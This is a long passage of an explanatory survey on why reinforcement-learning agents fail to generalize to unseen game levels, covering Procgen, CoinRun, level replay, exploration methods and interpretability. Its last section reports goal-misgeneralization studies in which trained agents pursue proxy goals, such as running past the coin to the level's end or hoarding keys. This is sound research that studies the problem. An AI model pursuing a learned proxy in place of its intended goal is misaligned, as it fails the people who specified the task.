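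The distinction matters because the best policy changes form. In a fully observed problem there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory, and standard algorithms look for one. In a POMDP the best policy generally uses memory, as the elimination strategy does. Without memory, the best policy generally has to be random. In the clothing game with no limit on guesses, a policy that names category y with probability π_y makes on average 1/π_y − 1 wrong guesses when y is correct. If p_y is the probability that y is correct, the expected number of mistakes is

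Σ p_y/π_y − 1,

which is smallest when π_y is proportional to √p_y. With two possible categories at 90% and 10%, the best memoryless agent names the likelier one 75% of the time and makes 0.6 mistakes per picture. Always naming the likelier one would never end the episode in a tenth of cases, while an agent that remembers its first guess makes only 0.1 mistakes.

An agent that always takes its most probable action in a platform or digging game can get stuck walking into the same wall. This may be why Keshari's Miner agents did far better on unseen levels when they sampled their actions instead.

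A policy can also be optimal in nearly every possible game and still have a poor expected return. Ghosh and colleagues give an example with two possible games. In one, the action "switch" earns 1 point per step, and in the other it loses c points. "Stay" always earns 0. Suppose the first game has a 99% probability and c is 199. Always switching is then optimal with 99% probability, but its expected return is −1 per step, which is worse than the −0.5 from picking actions at random. An algorithm that optimizes for the most likely game learns to switch.

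### What more levels change

Another of their examples shows why the number of levels matters. A robot zookeeper has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure if the robot reads it correctly. With only a few training zoos, the robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so the map is the better strategy in training. In a new zoo, the map is better only if the robot reads it correctly more than 95% of the time. With enough training zoos it will, but until then training favours the strategy that does worse in new zoos.

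Ghosh and colleagues built a method called LEEP on this idea. It draws four overlapping samples of the training levels and trains one policy on each with PPO, adding a penalty when a policy disagrees with the combination of all four. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns to each action and then rescales, so an action can remain likely even if only one policy favours it. They tested LEEP with 200 training levels on four Procgen games where earlier work had found generalization hard. On unseen levels, it beat PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish.

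When PPO trained on only 50 Maze levels, its return on unseen levels fell during training to below that of the random policy it started from. LEEP avoided this decline. The comparison does not isolate the role of uncertainty, because four separately trained policies without LEEP's penalty also improved on PPO, though by less. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four samples are a crude approximation of all the games consistent with the training data.

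Theory since 2024 has not produced a general formula for how many levels are enough, partly because for some games no number is enough. If two levels open on the same screen but need opposite first moves, the agent cannot tell from that screen which level it is in, however many levels it has practised. *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, in the worst case, efficient generalization requires the levels to share an optimal policy. CoinRun comes close to meeting this condition, because the screen shows the obstacles and one policy can play nearly every level well. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) defines the gap for n sampled levels when the agent learns from recorded play. It cites an earlier proof that, for some families of levels, an agent learning by its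 own play cannot find the best policy for each level.

*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) studies agents that learn in a single context and must then act in others, which is possible only if the problem has enough structure to link the contexts. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses ordinary training without such structure. It starts from the same observation as the CoinRun work, that agents overfit to a limited set of levels, and uses scores on held-out validation environments to adjust the training reward. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the field still lacks a principled understanding of how agents should learn from varied contexts.

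### Background details that track progress

The statistical argument allows for memorization but leaves open what a network memorizes. Song and colleagues found one answer in *Sonic the Hedgehog*. They trained agents on the 47 training levels of the Sonic benchmark and used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner, along with clouds and other background textures. These have no effect on play, but the timer rises and the background scrolls as Sonic advances, so both indicate how far along the level he is.

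The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It still reached a training reward of 5,000, the level at which they stopped training the ordinary agents. Because it couldn't see the platforms or enemies, it could only have learned what to do at each moment of the levels it practised. When they instead blacked out only the scoreboard, scores on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA-CNN. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so these modest gains of about 10% are probably real. The agents could still overfit to other cues, including the background.

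Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting, and they isolated it by building families of levels that differ only in appearance. If s is the true state of the game, the agent observes

φ_θ(s) = h( f(s), g_θ(s) ).

Here f encodes the state the same way on every level, g_θ encodes it differently on each level θ, and h joins the two into one image or list of numbers. The dynamics never change, so any generalization gap must come from the agent's use of g_θ.

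The simplest case is a linear control problem, where the reason for memorization can be worked out exactly. The state is a list of 100 numbers, and the best action is P s for some fixed matrix P. The agent receives W_c s, another 100 numbers, and W_θ s, which is 1,000 numbers scrambled differently on each level. Its action is

a = K₁W_c s + K₂W_θ s.

On one training level, the agent can work out the same action from the first part of the observation, the second part, or any mixture of the two. But W_θ scrambles the second part differently on each level, so an agent that relies on it chooses wrong actions on a new level. Song and colleagues show that in a one-step version of the problem, gradient descent from a random start cannot remove this reliance, so some gap between training and test performance must remain. In their experiments, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number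 of scrambled values.

To act optimally on several levels at once, the agent needs K₂W_θ to be the same for all of them. Each level after the first adds 100 conditions on every row of K₂, which has 1,000 entries. Eleven levels are therefore normally enough to force K₂ to zero, and the agent must then use the part of the observation that means the same thing on every level. Deep networks can store far more special cases than a matrix can, so this count does not carry over to CoinRun. But it shows why a cue that works on a few levels stops working as the number of levels grows.

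A network's size alone does not determine how many levels it can memorize. In another test, Song and colleagues showed convolutional networks only the scrambled part, so they could score only by memorizing. On the control problem, Nature-CNN could memorize 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA-CNN could memorize 2 but not 5, and a larger version of IMPALA-CNN could not memorize even 2. The larger version has about 823,000 parameters, compared with 600,000 for Nature-CNN, and generalizes best in CoinRun. The finite-class bound, which depends on the number of parameters, predicts the opposite order. Song and colleagues suggest that the additional residual blocks, which add a layer's input back to its output, steer training away from memorized solutions.

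Capacity alone did not help in CoinRun either. Sixteen networks, most of them designed to classify photographs, all scored 9 or 10 out of 10 on 100 training levels but only between 2.5 and 6.5 on unseen levels.

*Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from theory for agents tested with new visual distractions. According to its bound, the gap can be small only if the network's internal representations of the training and test scenes are close. A network that has learned to use the clouds will represent two scenes differently whenever their clouds differ.

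### Predicting the return takes level-specific knowledge

PPO trains a network for a second job that also draws it towards the particulars of a level. To judge whether an action turned out better than expected, the algorithm needs an expectation. This comes from the value function V(s), an estimate of the discounted return still to come from state s. Programs that learn from images usually compute the policy and the value with one shared network and train both together, by maximizing

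J_π − α₁L_V + α₂S,

where J_π is the policy objective, L_V is the squared error of the value estimate, S is a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied, and α₁ and α₂ are weights.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the policy and the value function need different information. They compare two levels of Ninja, a Procgen platform game that pays 10 points at the goal. Both levels open with the same arrangement of platform and bombs against different backgrounds, and the best move in both is to go right. But a standard agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, so with a discount factor of 0.999, the opening screens have values of about 9.76 and 9.51. The screens don't differ in any way that matters for play, so a network can predict both values correctly only by recognizing the level,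 for instance by its black or blue background. If the policy shares that network, it comes to respond to the background too.

Raileanu and Fergus's measurements fit this account. On a Ninja level, the value estimated by a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line as the episode went on, so the agent had evidently learned how many steps remained. The value estimated by an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not rise this way. They also trained agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels of Plunder and Maze. With more levels, scores on unseen levels rose and value estimates became less accurate. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because training on more levels would make values harder to memorize and improve play on unseen levels even if neither affected the other.

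A better test is to change the network and keep the levels. Fully separate policy and value networks had worked badly in earlier research, because the policy objective gives sparse, noisy feedback and a shared network learned most of what it knew about the images from the value objective. Raileanu and Fergus's method, DAAC, separates the two networks but also trains the policy network to predict the advantage, a relative measure that depends less than value does on how many steps remain. An extended version, IDAAC, adds a network trained to predict which of two moments in an episode came first, and trains the policy network to produce features that make this prediction impossible.

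After training on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, IDAAC averaged 163.7 on unseen levels and DAAC averaged 162.3, on a scale where PPO scores 100. Almost all of the gain over PPO therefore came from separating the policy and value networks, and IDAAC's extension of DAAC added less than the variation between runs. Phasic policy gradient, an earlier method that also largely separates the two, scored higher than IDAAC on the training levels (144.5 against 132.2) but lower on unseen ones (152.2 against 163.7). Scores on individual games show that several effects contribute to these averages.

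| Game | PPO, training | PPO, unseen | IDAAC, training | IDAAC, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 21.8 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 6.1 | 5.2 | 24.6 | 23.3 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

Dodgeball supports the theory most clearly, because IDAAC scored twice as high as PPO on unseen levels with barely any change in the training score. In Plunder, PPO had hardly any gap between training and unseen levels, and IDAAC's large gain comes from learning the game much better in the same amount of play. In Maze, the gap nearly disappeared because IDAAC did worse than PPO on the training levels, while its score on unseen levels was the same.

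To help separate the causes, Raileanu and Fergus compared DAAC with two partial versions of the method. One kept separate networks but had the policy network predict the value instead of the advantage, and the other kept a single network and added the advantage as an extra prediction. DAAC beat both in the four games they highlight. This suggests that training the policy on value errors harms generalization, though they acknowledge having no firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage works better.

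### Do interpretable features need varied levels?

If agents trained on few levels rely on accidental details, their networks should differ internally from those that have learned the game. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for this difference in CoinRun agents. They trained a small convolutional network with PPO for about 2 billion timesteps and searched its layers for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something identifiable in the image. In the third of five convolutional layers, they found features for coins, buzzsaws, and enemies moving left or right.

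The researchers tested these interpretations by editing the network. Removing the buzzsaw feature raised deaths from buzzsaws from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while failures from other causes stayed about the same. The original agent died on buzzsaws in 32.2% of levels when they were invisible, so the edited agent could still detect some of them by other means.

When Hilton and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 100 levels, most of this structure was missing. The value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as it did for Raileanu and Fergus's Ninja agent, and its underlying features responded to irrelevant background objects. This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network usually develops interpretable features if and only if its training data vary enough at the same level of abstraction as those features. CoinRun randomizes the layout of objects but has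 only a few visual patterns and simple rules. Accordingly, the interpretable features were the ones for objects, while earlier layers seemed to hold memorized colour patterns.

To test the idea, they trained two agents on each of seven sets of levels. Two researchers then independently rated eight features from each agent, without being shown how many levels it had trained on. For each set, the table gives the average percentage of levels the two agents completed, and the average and range of the four feature ratings.

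| Training levels | Training score | Unseen-level score | Features rated interpretable (%) | Range of ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 20 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 99.8 | 67.3 | 13 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 99.7 | 74.2 | 14 | 10–21 |
| 3,000 | 99.6 | 90.1 | 35 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 99.4 | 97.5 | 68 | 54–90 |
| 30,000 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 85 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 84 | 70–96 |

Performance on unseen levels and the interpretability of features both rise with the number of training levels, but performance rises earlier. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, the agents improved by 11 points on unseen levels while their features became no easier to interpret. At 3,000 levels, they completed 90% of unseen levels, but the raters could interpret only about a third of their features. Most of the rise in interpretability came later, when the agents had little room left to improve. An agent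 can therefore generalize fairly well with features that people find hard to interpret, at least by this measure.

The interpretability ratings are rough. For the same agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 53% of the features interpretable and the other 9%. Hilton and colleagues note that the raters could guess something about the number of levels from how smoothly the value estimate rose, and that the raters stopped once the trend seemed clear, which could bias the result. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

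Feature visualization, which generates an image to excite a chosen part of a network, works well on networks trained on photographs but produced only clouds of colour for CoinRun. If a lack of visual variety was the cause, more variety should have helped. The researchers retrained the agent on a version of the game with computer-generated characters and objects, and tried adding noise to the images, but the visualizations did not improve. This is evidence against a simple version of the variety explanation. They think an agent can still solve the game by spotting small groups of pixels, so the added variety never forced it to recognize more than that. They suggest that variety may matter only in relation to what the task requires.

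Some features also appear together in every level, even when layouts are randomized. Every CoinRun level ends with a coin and a long wall, and Hilton and colleagues point out that a network could divide the credit for a high value between them in many ways with much the same result. Adding levels from the same generator cannot resolve this ambiguity, which also lets an agent learn a proxy goal.

Later measurements support part of their account. Raileanu and Fergus found the same smoothly rising value estimates in agents trained on few levels, but not in agents trained on 10,000. They did not rate how interpretable the agents' features were, so their results bear on the memorized countdown but do not test the diversity hypothesis.

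## What lowers the number of levels an agent needs?

The deeper of the two CoinRun networks collected the coin on 80% of unseen levels after training on 500 levels, and on 98% after training on an unlimited supply. Researchers have tried to close this gap without adding levels by changing the network and the training method, choosing more carefully which levels it trains on, exposing it to more of each level, and changing the level generator.

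Replacing Nature-CNN with the deeper IMPALA-CNN cut the number of training levels needed to reach the same performance on unseen levels from about 8,000 to 1,000. The two networks are about the same size, so the gain came from the design.

### Changes to the network and its training

Regularization is the general name for changes to training that make it harder for a network to fit the peculiarities of its training data. Researchers who train image classifiers use it routinely. In reinforcement learning it had little visible benefit as long as agents trained and tested on the same levels. Cobbe and colleagues tested four standard methods on IMPALA-CNN agents with 500 CoinRun levels:

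- An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights, times a small constant, to the quantity that training minimizes. A constant of 10⁻⁴ worked best.
- Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training, each with a fixed probability. The best probability was 0.1.
- Cutout, a form of data augmentation, covers random rectangles of each image with random colours.
- Batch normalization rescales the outputs of each convolutional layer by the mean and spread of the current batch of data.

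Dropout, an L2 penalty, Cutout and batch normalization each narrowed the gap between training and test performance. Dropout narrowed it less than the L2 penalty did, even though the dropout agents trained for twice as many timesteps because they learned slowly. Agents that trained with the L2 penalty, Cutout and batch normalization together did only slightly better than agents with one of them. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that these methods address much the same cause.

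Adding randomness helped more than any of the other four methods. In one version, the agent took a random action instead of its chosen one with a small probability ε at each timestep. In the other, the researchers increased the weight of PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions. The two gave similar gains. These agents trained for 512 million timesteps and the L2 agents for 256 million, so the ranking does not compare equal amounts of training. Randomness combined poorly with the other methods, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

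This result is compatible with the maze experiments of Zhang and colleagues, whose agents overfitted despite sticky actions and random starts, because randomness can reduce memorization without preventing it. Cobbe and colleagues also expect the benefit to differ between games and to be smaller where the game is already unpredictable. They did not test why randomness helps. A random action can disrupt a memorized sequence of button presses, and it can also push the agent into parts of the level that its usual route misses. Later work on exploration, described below, suggests that reaching those parts matters.

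Larger networks also help, although a bound based on counting policies would suggest the opposite. In the Procgen study, Cobbe and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of channels in each layer of IMPALA-CNN, which multiplies the number of parameters by about 4 and 16. They trained each version on 500 levels of every game. Wider networks did significantly better on unseen levels, though some games gained more than others, and Nature-CNN almost completely failed to learn. The wider networks also learned faster on unlimited levels, where memorization is impossible, so part of their advantage on unseen levels comes from being better at the game in general. In CoinRun, the gains tapered off for networks larger than an IMPALA-CNN with five residual blocks instead of three and twice the channels.

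Moulin and Elbers (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, tried to reward generalization directly. They trained 3,000 agents on 20 CoinRun levels each, tested every agent on 500 unseen levels, and trained a second network to predict that test score from the agent's weights. They then added the predicted score to PPO's objective and report that the resulting agents generalized better than ordinary ones. The 3,000 agents each trained for only 150,000 timesteps, compared with 256 million in the CoinRun sweep, so differences in their test scores probably reflect how much of the game each had learned as well as how well it generalized.

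### Choosing which levels to practise

When training samples levels uniformly at random, an improving agent spends more and more of its practice on levels it already plays well, and it learns almost nothing from levels far beyond its ability.

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* describes an early method for training agents on generated levels whose difficulty can be set between 0 and 1. Training started at 0, and the difficulty rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. In Frogs, a version of the arcade game Frogger, agents trained with this method won 57% of full-difficulty test levels, while agents trained only at full difficulty won none. But in Boulderdash, a digging game, the difficulty never rose above 0.2 during training, and agents trained with this method scored lower than agents trained only at full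 difficulty.

Many generators have no such setting. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, proposed a method that only has to be able to load a given level again. It works as follows:

1. Before each episode, the algorithm decides whether to introduce a new level or replay an old one. The chance of a replay equals the share of training levels already seen, so after 50 of 200 levels it is one in four.
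2. The agent plays the level, and the algorithm gives the level a score S for how much the agent could still learn from it.
3. The algorithm ranks all levels seen so far by score. Level i gets a probability P_S proportional to (1/rank_i)^(1/β), where a small β favours the top of the ranking.
4. It also computes a staleness probability P_C, proportional to the number of episodes since it last chose the level.
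5. For a replay, it draws a level from the mixture P = (1 − ρ)P_S + ρP_C.

The score comes from errors in the value estimate V. At each timestep, the error is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

the reward just received plus the new estimate, minus the old one. The score is the average size of the accumulated errors over an episode of T steps,

S = (1/T) Σ_t | Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k |,

where λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors count.

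Consider a game that gives a reward only at the end of a level. If the agent always fails a level, it learns to predict no reward, so its prediction errors are near zero. The errors are also small if it always completes the level in the same way, because it predicts the right reward. If it completes the level half the time, its prediction is too high or too low in every episode. Scoring levels by the size of these errors therefore favors levels at the edge of the agent's ability, and the favored levels become harder as the agent improves.

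In Procgen, the best settings were β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1. The exponent 1/β is 10, so the second-ranked level gets about a thousandth of the weight of the first (1/2¹⁰). Nearly all score-based replays go to the top level until a new episode changes its score. The other levels' scores go out of date as the policy changes, so the method also needs the staleness term. It improved on uniform sampling only when both the score and staleness terms contributed.

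The researchers trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game in the easy setting, with ten runs per method. For comparison, they included UCB-DrAC, an image-augmentation method that then led this benchmark. The table gives average returns on unseen levels for some of the games, and the last row covers all sixteen.

| Game | PPO, uniform sampling | UCB-DrAC | Prioritized level replay | Both methods |
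|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 3.7 | 8.7 | 10.9 | 14.3 |
| Dodgeball | 1.7 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Leaper | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Heist | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Ninja | 6.0 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| CoinRun | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| StarPilot | 26.8 | 31.7 | 27.9 | 29.6 |
| All 16 games (PPO = 100) | 100.0 | 129.8 | 128.3 | 176.4 |

Combining the two methods improved on PPO by 76% on average, but BigFish and Dodgeball account for much of that. The average gain across the other fourteen games is about 30%, and the median gain over all sixteen is about 21%. Prioritized replay alone made a statistically significant improvement in ten games. In Heist, PPO again did no better than the random play that Keshari measured, so the combination's 4.9 may be the only score in that row that shows any skill. On the hard setting of the games, the average gains were 35% for prioritized replay and 83%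 for the combination.

The choice of level mattered most in mazes from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds where rewards are hard to find. In one maze environment, agents trained with prioritized replay on 6,000 levels outscored agents that sampled uniformly from the full set of about 4 billion. The replay algorithm took around 4,000 updates to find a useful order and then moved steadily to harder mazes. With uniform sampling, agents presumably practiced mostly on mazes they could not yet solve, so they learned little from the larger set.

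The method is now widely used. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses nearly the same sampling formula and keeps only high-scoring levels in a fixed-size buffer. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) notes that the original method does not guarantee robust performance, and modifies it to provide a guarantee based on regret. This variant is important when the agent may be learning a proxy goal.

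In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) applied prioritized replay to agents that could not play the real game. They trained a world model, a network that predicts the next screen from past screens and actions, on recorded play from seven Procgen games. The agents then practised only inside the world model. Instead of a seed, the algorithm stored a starting screen and the number of steps to imagine from it, and it replayed the starting points it had scored highest. The researchers report much better results on unseen levels than earlier methods that learn from recordings. Because the agents had no live play, their game scores are not comparable with those in the table.

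### Seeing more of each level

An agent that has found a good route through a level tends to repeat it and learns little about the rest of the level. On an unseen level, a small mistake can put it in the kind of place it never visited in training.

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) showed the effect with a single training level, a five-by-five grid with the goal in one corner. In training, the agent always starts in a neighbouring corner, four moves from the goal. At test time it starts in the diagonally opposite corner, eight moves away. The agent stores its estimate Q(s,a) for every square and move in a table rather than a neural network, so a network's features cannot be the cause of any failure.

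The researchers compared two ways of exploring. With ε-greedy exploration, the agent usually takes the move with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. With the other, known as an upper confidence bound, it takes the move that maximizes

Q(s,a) + c √( ln t / n(s,a) ),

where t is the number of timesteps so far, n(s,a) counts how often the agent has made that move from that square, and c is a constant. Rarely tried moves therefore get a bonus. Both agents soon played the training level perfectly. Over 100 runs, only the second reliably found the best route from the new start.

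The team built a method called EDE to apply this idea to games with images. Several copies of the network's final layers each predict a range of possible returns for every action, and the agent favours actions on which the copies disagree. This disagreement reflects uncertainty that more experience could reduce, whereas practice on the same screen cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which level the agent is in. Agents that explored using both kinds of uncertainty did much worse on unseen levels.

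With 200 levels of each Procgen game, EDE's median score on unseen levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it builds on. EDE's average score was close to that of IDAAC, which uses separate policy and value networks. Some of EDE's gain over QR-DQN comes from faster learning rather than better generalization. In Crafter, a survival game that makes a new level for every episode, replacing only the exploration method raised the score of a similar algorithm from 4.3% to 11.7%.

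In the grid experiment, the agent could have visited the new starting square during training. On a new CoinRun level, an agent sees screens that it could not have reached by exploring the training levels. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) call such levels unreachable. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, they asked whether exploration still helps on them, which the grid experiment leaves open.

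The simplest example has four training levels, each a cross with the goal at its centre. Each level has a different background colour and starts the agent at a different end of the cross. If the agent only follows the best route, it makes one kind of move per colour, so colour perfectly predicts the right move. If it also visits the other three ends in each level, it learns from 16 combinations of colour and position instead of 4, and colour no longer predicts the right move. PPO agents learned the four levels perfectly but failed when the background was white, while agents trained from all the ends of the cross succeeded. The extra states within each level broke the link between an irrelevant cue and the right action, as extra levels would have done.

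Exploration can also create new false links. When an agent tries actions that its own policy would not take, its estimates of what follows are often wrong, and fitting those estimates can teach it the false links. In Four Rooms, a grid of four connected rooms where the doorways and the goal move from level to level, Weltevrede and colleagues found that adding random moves to the training data slightly improved scores on unseen levels but made the value estimates less accurate.

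Explore-Go avoids the problem by keeping exploration separate from the experience the agent learns from. Each training episode begins with a random number of steps in which the agent explores and ignores the reward. The algorithm then treats the state the agent reaches as the start of an ordinary episode and learns only from what happens next. With 200 training levels in Four Rooms, this improved the scores of both PPO and DQN on 200 unreachable levels, although each agent learned from less data for the same amount of play. Agents that explored more of each level but had less accurate value estimates did worse. Explore-Go also worked in a first-person maze and in simulated control tasks. Nearly all of these tasks require the agent to reach a particular state, so it is uncertain how well the method would work in other kinds of games.

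### How much of the shortfall these methods close

The Procgen averages measure how much a method improves on PPO, not how close it comes to the score that unlimited training levels would give. That can be roughly estimated in games with a known maximum score. In CoinRun, PPO scores 8.6 out of 10 after training on 200 levels, so unlimited levels could add at most 1.4 points. IDAAC scores 9.4, which closes at least 57% of the gap between PPO and unlimited levels, and prioritized replay with image augmentation scores 9.0, which closes at least 29%. In Ninja, where the maximum is also 10, prioritized replay raises the score from 6.0 to 7.2 and closes at least 30% of the gap.

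The true shares are probably higher, since agents with unlimited levels would also miss some coins in this protocol's 25 million timesteps. But the CoinRun scores vary by about 0.4 between runs, as much as the gain from prioritized replay with augmentation. In these two games, changing the method achieves a good part of the gain that more levels would have given, but more levels could still help.

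### Many seeds can carry little variety

All these methods take the generator as given, and a generator can produce an enormous number of levels that differ in few important ways. For example, a generator that places ten objects, each in any of 100 positions, can make 10²⁰ layouts without producing a new kind of obstacle.

The generators in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* could make about 10⁸ to 10²⁴ levels, depending on the difficulty, and agents played a new one in every episode. The researchers then tested the agents on five human-designed levels per game. The Frogs agents that won 57% of difficult generated levels won none of the human-designed ones. In Boulderdash, agents earned 28% of the maximum score on difficult generated levels but only 10–20% on human-designed ones. Agents did better in Solarfox, in which the player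 collects gems while dodging fire, with 63% on generated levels and 45–76% on human-designed ones.

To see why the agents failed on human-designed levels, the researchers reduced the layouts of 1,000 generated levels per game to two dimensions and plotted the human-designed levels among them. In Boulderdash, every human-designed level lay far from the generated ones, which look like caves, while the human-designed levels have open spaces. One human-designed Frogs level has a river on the row where the player starts, which the generator never produces. The other four Frogs levels lay close to a cluster of generated levels, and the researchers could not fully explain why the agents failed on them too.

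Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, compared four map generators for training a simulated wheeled robot that navigates by laser scanner. The "sparse" generator scatters obstacles in open space, "maze" builds corridors, and "graph" links random points with passages that meet at odd angles. The fourth, wave function collapse (WFC), assembles warehouses, caverns and other layouts from tiles, following rules about which tiles may touch. They trained one policy on each generator and a fifth on all of them. Each policy trained for 100 million timesteps, with fresh maps after every million, so none was short of maps. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 new maps per generator on which the robot reached its goal, averaged over three runs.

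| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Graph | WFC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Graph | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| WFC | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The policy trained on sparse maps had a generalization gap near zero on new sparse maps but crashed in 97% of mazes. More sparse maps would hardly have helped, because open space never requires the robot to follow a corridor. The policy trained on mazes transferred much better, solving 85% of sparse maps.

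The policy trained on all four kinds of map came within half a point of each specialist on the specialist's own maps, or beat it, with only a quarter of the training on that kind. The WFC policy, whose single generator already mixes several kinds of layout, was the best specialist on average.

The combined policy still failed on 23% of mazes, mostly by running out of time rather than crashing. Jestel and colleagues then gave the robot the directions of the next five half-metre stretches of a route from a standard path planner. This raised average success over the four generators from 90.2% to 98.9%. Many of the remaining failures therefore came from the difficulty of planning a long route from a laser scan, which more varied training maps might not have fixed.

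## Can an agent handle new levels and still pursue the wrong goal?

Yes, an agent can play new CoinRun levels well without having learned to seek coins, because the coin is always at the far right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

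### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with PPO for 200 million timesteps on 100,000 levels, about ten times as many levels as agents needed to close the generalization gap in the most demanding Procgen games. The test levels differed from the training levels only in the coin's position.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different learning algorithm and a pool of almost 100 million training levels. Their agent also learned to reach the end of the level and typically ignored a coin in the middle.

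An agent that runs through a whole level hits some coins by accident, so the number it collects can overstate how much it is seeking them. Shah and colleagues therefore made the coin invisible, and their agent earned nearly the same reward as before. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on *CoinRun* with the original recipe and found that it got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A blind policy that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.5%. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters. Langosco and colleagues, however, found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that ignored it would have, so the coin may have had a slight influence.

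In this agent, the policy (also called the actor) and the value estimate (the critic) learned different proxies. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 screens from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. Hilton and colleagues had noted that the coin and the final wall always appear together, and the critic seems to have associated reward mostly with the wall.

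Langosco and colleagues then made the final wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, although the critic's value estimate in a typical episode peaked just before the wall. An actor consistent with the critic would have stopped there. The policy had never faced this choice in training, because the coin beside the wall ended the episode. They conclude that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

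### Corners, colours and keys

The same team produced the failure in three other games. In a version of Procgen's Maze, they always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they then put it in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

In the second maze game, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, so it could not rely on a fixed location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). Training did not determine whether the agent should prefer a red line or a yellow gem, so whether this choice was an error depends on what the designer wanted.

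In Keys and Chests, adapted from Heist, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display in a corner of the screen.

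### How to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill

Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition that leaves out agents that simply break down on unfamiliar levels. Theirs compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Either an agent pursuing some goal G produced it, or a "device" d did, meaning a fixed rule for responding to observations that does not optimize anything. Given prior weights η over the possible goals and devices, the probability of the trajectory under each explanation is

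p_agt(τ) = Σ_G p(τ|G) η(G)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) η(d).

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the shifted test environment and, on average over the trajectories τ it produces there, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), meaning that a model of goal-directed agents assigns the trajectories higher probability than a model of devices without goals. The trajectories also indicate which goal G fits best, because the probability of G given τ is proportional to p(τ|G) η(G), where η(G) is the prior probability of the goal.

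The researchers checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with scripted paths. The middle columns of the table are negative log-probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Some goal | Some device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30.0 | 0.9999 |
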